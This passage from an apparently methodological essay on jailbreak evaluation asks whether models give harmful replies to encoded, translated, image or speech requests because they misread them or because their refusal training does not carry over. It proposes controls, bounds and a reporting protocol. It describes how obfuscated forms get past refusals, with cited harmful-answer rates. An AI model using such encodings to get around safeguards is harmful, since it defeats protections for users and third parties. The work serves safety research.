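Whether missing the danger is a lack of capability depends on why the model missed it. If the model lacks knowledge of the chemistry of cleaning fluids, that is a lack of capability, and practice in refusing won't fix it. But a model that can describe a plan to film a woman without her noticing has all the facts it needs. If it doesn't identify the plan as harmful, its training has failed to teach it that such filming counts as harm.

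Some of the evidence suggests that the failures come from training. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4% of the requests that threatened another person in view but only 46.8% of those that threatened the user. When the threat was to the user, the models most often said there was no harm. Videos for both kinds of request come from the same collections, so trouble recognizing what they show is unlikely to explain the gap. The models may be treating a risk to oneself as a personal choice. That view is defensible for some of these requests, in which case the disagreement would be about values.

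Pan and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining MiniCPM-o 2.6. Before retraining, its conditional harmful rate, which covers only inputs the model could describe, was 62.3% when the harmful words appeared in an image. Safety training on text alone lowered this to 40.5% at best, while training on images with text lowered it to 13.6%. Since the model could already describe these inputs, it mostly lacked safety training on inputs in that form. Its score on a test of general ability hardly changed, but the study doesn't report how often the retrained model refused harmless requests. Matching the training to the input helped least when images and speech were combined. Pan and colleagues think those cases need more reasoning. If so, capability matters there too.

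A simple way to tell the two failures apart for a given request would be to describe the whole scene in plain written English and ask the model what could go wrong. If its answer includes the danger, the model has the knowledge but failed to apply it to the video. If not, it probably lacks the knowledge.

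## What each kind of control can and cannot tell apart

Researchers use seven kinds of control to separate misunderstanding from weak safety training. One kind restores comprehension, for example by describing a video to the model in plain English. Each control depends on an assumption that has failed in at least one experiment.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it assumes | Case that exposed a weakness |
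|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the reply | Off-topic replies passing as successful attacks | The reply shows whether the model understood | Maddula's annotator agreed with only 15 of 25 labels on the line between safe response and misreading |
| Matched harmless requests | A form that the model can't use, or refuses on sight | The harmless request is as easy to read, and the model is willing to answer it | Two of the models that Ceccatelli and colleagues tested refused 61.8% and 35.0% of harmless requests spoken in one language |
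| Benchmark questions in the same form | A general loss of skill | The questions are as hard to read as the harmful requests | With stray letters added, a model that Li and colleagues trained scored 1.7% to 10% on exams but gave 60.7% harmful replies |
| Response-free tests | Refusals distorting the comprehension score | The model uses the same meaning when it replies | In Bin Safi's tests, Qwen3 4B identified 78.5% of Arabizi requests but answered or refused only 4% |
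| A model without refusal training | Refusals lowering the score | The control model reads as well as the model under test | Dolphin couldn't read Base64, though GPT-4 could |
| Internal probes | A complete absence of information about harm | The probe detects harm and not wording, and the model uses what the probe finds | Probes flagged 63% to 92% of harmless requests that kept the structure of harmful ones |
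| Restoring comprehension | A general loss of the tendency to refuse | Decoding changes only what the model understands | A Llama model that could already read its encoding gave 14.3% harmful replies instead of 41.3% when Li and colleagues made it restate requests first |

Some of these controls are useful together because they err in opposite directions. Exam questions tend to understate how much a model understands, and four-way tests tend to overstate it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in plain English and 20% in some other form. In that other form, it scores 40% on an exam and 80% on a four-way test after a correction for guessing. If the share of requests it understood lies between those two scores, it gave harmful answers to between 25% and 50% of the requests it understood. Even the lower figure is far above the plain-English rate, so not knowing exactly how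 much the model understood wouldn't change the conclusion.

A second control adds much less if it has the same weakness as the first. For example, a second AI judge would have to guess whether the model understood the input from the same short refusal that the first judge saw.

### What a matched request has to share

A good harmless partner for the question "Which tools does a person need to cut down a stop sign?" is "Which tools does a person need to put up a stop sign?" The two are about equally long, share most of their words and call for a short list. A model that recognizes only "tools" and "stop sign" will treat them alike. If a model declines the first and answers the second, and does so for many such pairs, it is very probably responding to the verbs.

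The harmful and harmless requests have to go through the same shift, including any message that announces it. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the announcement alone made Llama 3.1 8B refuse most harmless requests. A harmless set without the announcement would have made the model look much more willing to answer than it was in the safety test.

Length matters because models tend to lose more accuracy when the altered text is longer, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude. Difficulty here means how hard the text is to read, not how hard the subject is. A model may read a simply worded question about quantum chemistry without error and still answer it wrong.

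The reply format includes the language of the reply, its maximum length, and whether the model picks a letter or writes freely. GPT-3.5 seemed unable to read Base64 partly because it also had to write in it. A model may also pass a multiple-choice comprehension test but fail to write a coherent reply in the same form as the input.

The more words a harmless request shares with the harmful one it is matched to, the more likely a cautious model is to refuse it too, and researchers can learn little about comprehension from a refused request. They can check for such refusals by sending the harmless requests in plain English first. But if they then drop every pair whose harmless request the model refuses, the remaining pairs will be those that sound least alarming, and the results may not hold for the rest. It is better to keep all the pairs and report the plain-English refusals alongside the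 others.

### Average skill and a single request

Suppose a model correctly follows 80 of 100 harmless requests in a shifted form. If the harmful requests match them well, the model probably understands about 80% of those too, but the average doesn't show which ones.

The 80% may also be too high for the harmful set. Harmful requests often depend on one unusual word, such as the name of a drug, and a model that can follow everyday requests in a cipher may still garble that word. Or the 80% may be too low, as the exam scores were for text with stray letters.

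Researchers can do better by testing whether the model understands each harmful request and comparing the result with its reply to that request. Bin Safi did this for 600 combinations of request, model and rewriting. The models failed to identify the meaning in 160 of them. In eight of the twelve pairings of model and rewriting, the models refused none of the requests they had failed to understand, which an average would have hidden.

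### Rates and bounds in an invented example

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in plain English and in two shifted forms.

| | Plain English | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered harmfully | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Refused | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| Misread | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Raw rate of harmful answers | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Rate among understood requests | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Rate if the model had understood all 100 | 10% | 20% to 70% | 5% to 55% |

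The rate among understood requests leaves out the misread ones, so for Form A it is 20 out of 50. The last row keeps all 100 requests and considers the two extremes for the 50 that the model misread. It might have refused every one of them, or answered every one:

lowest rate = answered / all requests

highest rate = (answered + misread) / all requests

For Form A, even the lowest possible rate is twice the plain-English rate. If the labels are right, the model is less inclined to refuse in Form A, whatever it would have done with the requests it misread. For Form B, we can't tell whether the model is more or less inclined to refuse, because the possible rates range from half to more than five times the plain-English rate. Form B's raw rate makes the model look safer than in plain English, while its rate among understood requests suggests no change.

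The range is always as wide as the share of requests the model misread. Testing 10,000 requests instead of 100 would reduce the effect of chance, but if the model misread half of them, the range would still be 50 percentage points wide.

Chance matters for Form A too. If the 20 requests that the model answered in Form A include all ten that it answered in plain English, ten requests changed from refused to answered and none changed back. If the form made no difference, an imbalance that large would occur about once in 500 tests. If the two groups don't overlap, 20 requests changed from refused to answered and ten changed the other way, which would happen about once in ten tests. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study has to keep the result for each request.

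The bounds also assume that the labels are correct. If ten of the 30 refusals in Form A were blind, the model understood only 40 requests and answered half of them, and the range widens to between 20% and 80%. The conclusion would be weakened more if the judge had wrongly counted ten confused replies as harmful, because the lowest rate would fall to 10% and there would no longer be evidence against the model.

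### Why the understood requests may be unusual

The requests a model understands may differ in other ways from those it misreads, which is called the selection problem. For example, the model might understand short requests and misread long ones, and it might also be more willing to answer one kind than the other, whatever form the requests take.

In Form B, the model answered five of the 50 requests it understood. Suppose its ten harmful answers in plain English were all to requests it misunderstood in Form B. Then, on the 50 requests it understood in both forms, it went from refusing all of them to answering five, so Form B made it less safe. Now suppose all ten were to requests it also understood in Form B. Then it went from answering ten of the 50 to answering five, so Form B made it safer. Both cases fit the table, so comparing the two 10% figures can't distinguish them.

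In Maddula's counts, the five models gave harmful help on 22.9% of all requests in plain text. When digits replaced letters, they gave harmful help on 3.8% of the requests they seemed to understand, but the plain-text rate for those same requests was only 9.9%. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from leaving out the other replies, many of them from Mistral 7B. Only the fall from 9.9% to 3.8% could be due to the digit substitution.

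The bounds for the digit form run from 2.4% to 39.6%, too wide a range to show much about what the models would do if they could read it. For invisible characters, which the models hardly ever misread, the bounds run from 17.2% to 17.9%. Both bounds are clearly below the plain-text rate, so misreading can't explain the drop in this case.

### Principal stratification

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients die before an outcome can be measured. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses this problem in a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life. Comparing the survivors in the two groups can mislead. If the drug keeps the frailest patients alive, the treated survivors will include more frail people, and the drug may seem to reduce quality of life.

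One alternative is to count death as a bad outcome and compare everyone. According to *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021), this measures a real effect of the treatment, but mixes its effect on survival with its effect on quality of life. The raw rate of harmful answers similarly mixes a form's effect on whether the model understands a request with its effect on whether the model refuses it. The rate accurately measures how often a form gets harmful help from the model, but not whether the form weakens refusal.

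Frangakis and Rubin introduced principal stratification in 2002 to deal with this. The method groups patients by what would happen both with and without the treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* names the four groups, and the names also work for requests if plain English counts as the treatment.

| Group in a trial | Counterpart among requests | Number in Form A |
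|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors, who live either way | Understood in both forms | 50 |
| Protected, who live only if treated | Understood only in plain English | 50 |
| Harmed, who live only if untreated | Understood only in the shifted form | 0 |
| Never-survivors, who die either way | Understood in neither form | 0 |

Only patients who would survive under either treatment, the "always-survivors", have a quality of life to compare. Similarly, a fair comparison of requests includes only those the model understands in both forms.

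In a trial, each patient gets only one treatment, so researchers can't see which patients are always-survivors, those who would survive under either treatment. They usually add an assumption called monotonicity, that the treatment never kills a patient who would otherwise have survived. Here, monotonicity means that a model that understands a request in the shifted form would also understand it in plain English. This is usually reasonable, but it could fail for a model built mainly for Arabic, or when a translation clears up an ambiguity in the English.

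Monotonicity reveals the size of each group but not the effect within it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives bounds on that effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a study sends different requests in each form, chosen at random. Let p be the rate of harmful answers in plain English and q the share of requests that the model would understand in both forms. If the model understands everything in plain English, its plain-English rate on that group lies between

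lowest = the larger of 0 and (p − (1 − q)) / q

highest = the smaller of 1 and p / q

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.50, the range is 0% to 20%. In Form A, the model answered 40% of the requests in this group, so the form raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 to 40 percentage points. In Form B, it answered 10%, so the change is between a fall of 10 points and a rise of 10 points.

Researchers who study models can usually avoid these bounds because they can send the same request in both forms, each in a fresh conversation, whereas a drug trial can't observe a patient with and without the drug at the same time. They can then see which requests the model understood both times and how it replied to each. Randomness is still a problem, since a model may understand a request on one try and misread it on the next. Several tries per request would show how often that happens.

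The framework also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that the treatment comes in only one version, as *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor and other populations* (2024) explains. Using a fresh conversation for each request satisfies the first condition. The second requires one fixed Zulu translation of each request, because a better translation is a different treatment.

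The comparison within one group doesn't show what would happen if the model understood everything, and that question may not have an answer. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* stresses that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined, not just unrecorded. If a model understands a request on three tries out of ten, we can look at what it does on those three. But if it can never read Base64, we would have to retrain it or help it decode the text to see what it would do, and either change might affect its refusals. The range of 20% to 70% for Form A therefore describes an imagined model that reads better but is otherwise the same.

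*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* similarly objects that principal stratification concerns an unknown part of the population, which may be too small to guide decisions, and relies on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. Testing the same requests in both forms answers much of the first objection because it identifies the group, but the group can still be very small. If a model understands three requests in 100, its behaviour on those three is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a successor that will understand 90.

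### What it means to have a capability

All of these calculations depend on deciding whether a model understood a request, but a model may understand a request without showing it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction. A system may do badly on a test because of superficial constraints that have little to do with what it knows. For a language model, these could include a tendency to refuse, a short limit on replies, or a bias towards option B on multiple-choice questions.

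Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that researchers can apply to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model tries to do a task, in this sense, if its output is best explained as directed at that task, which doesn't require a mind. One way to check is to change the input. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

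For example, a model that is really adding 23 and 34 will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user has told it to output 57 whatever the question, it will get 23 + 34 right but fail the first check, because it will still output 57 for 24 + 34.

Comparing a harmful request with a matched harmless one applies the same check to refusals. Swapping "cut down" for "put up" changes the task, so the reply should change. Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless requests in look-alike letters as often as harmful ones, so by this test its refusals were not responses to the harm.

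On this account, safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful and leaves its ability to succeed intact, so a refusal is a non-attempt. Harding and Sharadin would discard non-attempts before measuring a capability and advise caution when few attempts remain, which is sensible for exam scores.

Applied carelessly to shifted requests, though, the rule would hide failures of understanding. A researcher might discard an off-topic reply as a non-attempt because it doesn't address the user's request. Discarding every such reply would remove most of the misreadings and make a model that could hardly read the shifted form look capable. Researchers can avoid this by treating reading and answering as separate tasks. Mistral's recipe for tomato sauce followed a failed attempt to decode the harmful request, so it counts as a failure at reading even though it was not an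 attempt at answering.

The definition is also broad, because it requires success only in some set of conditions. A four-way test could supply those conditions, so Qwen3 4B would count as capable of identifying many Arabizi requests that it almost never responds to properly. This sense of capability suits a developer who wants to know what a better prompt might bring out. The conditional rate requires a narrower sense, in which the model must understand requests under the conditions in which it replies to them. Harding and Sharadin allow for such "deployment-specific" abilities, and much of the disagreement over whether a model "understands" romanised Arabic is about which sense to use.

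Fine-tuning changes a model, so a version without refusal training gives only indirect evidence about the version that people use. The evidence is better if removing the refusals took little retraining.

### A protocol and what to report

A study that wants to separate the two failures could proceed as follows.

1. Write a harmless partner for each harmful request. Before looking at any safety results, decide what will count as understanding.
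2. Send both requests in plain English and in the shifted form, several times each, in fresh conversations with the same settings.
3. Sort the replies into harmful help, refusals, misreadings and unusable text. Ask people to check a sample with extra replies from the doubtful cases.
4. Test comprehension of each harmful request separately, without asking the model to respond to it, and check that the model can handle the test's format.
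5. Compare harmful answers in the two forms, using only requests that the model understood in both.
6. Calculate the range for all requests. If it includes the plain-English rate, try restoring comprehension or testing a version without refusal training, and present the result as evidence about that changed set-up.

The report should give the number and percentage of replies in each category. Ideally, it should also show how many requests moved from each category in plain English to each category in the shifted form. Maddula published part of such a table, for the requests that drew harmful help in plain text, and the 9.9% figure above comes from it. The report should list refusal rates for the harmless partners next to those for the harmful requests. Li and colleagues similarly recommend reporting any change in safety together with the change in skill in the same form.

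Agreement between judges should be reported separately for each form of input, because unfamiliar text can produce unusual replies. In Bin Safi's study, two AI judges decided whether the model had engaged with each request. They agreed on 95.0% of a sample of replies to requests in Arabic script, but on 76.7% for Arabizi. Reporting which categories the judges confused also helps. In the speech study by Ceccatelli and colleagues, 21 of the 24 disagreements between two human annotators were about whether a reply was harmful or off topic. The researchers point out that these disagreements mostly don't affect the distinction between refusing and complying, but the distinction between harmful and off-topic replies is the most important one for separating compliance from misreading.

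Settings can affect results as much as the form does. Bin Safi cites earlier work in which changing only the length limit on replies shifted attack success rates by up to 30 points, so a study should state that limit and use the same one throughout.

The range for all requests should appear wherever the raw rate does, including in the abstract. For Form B, that means printing "5% to 55%" next to the 5%.
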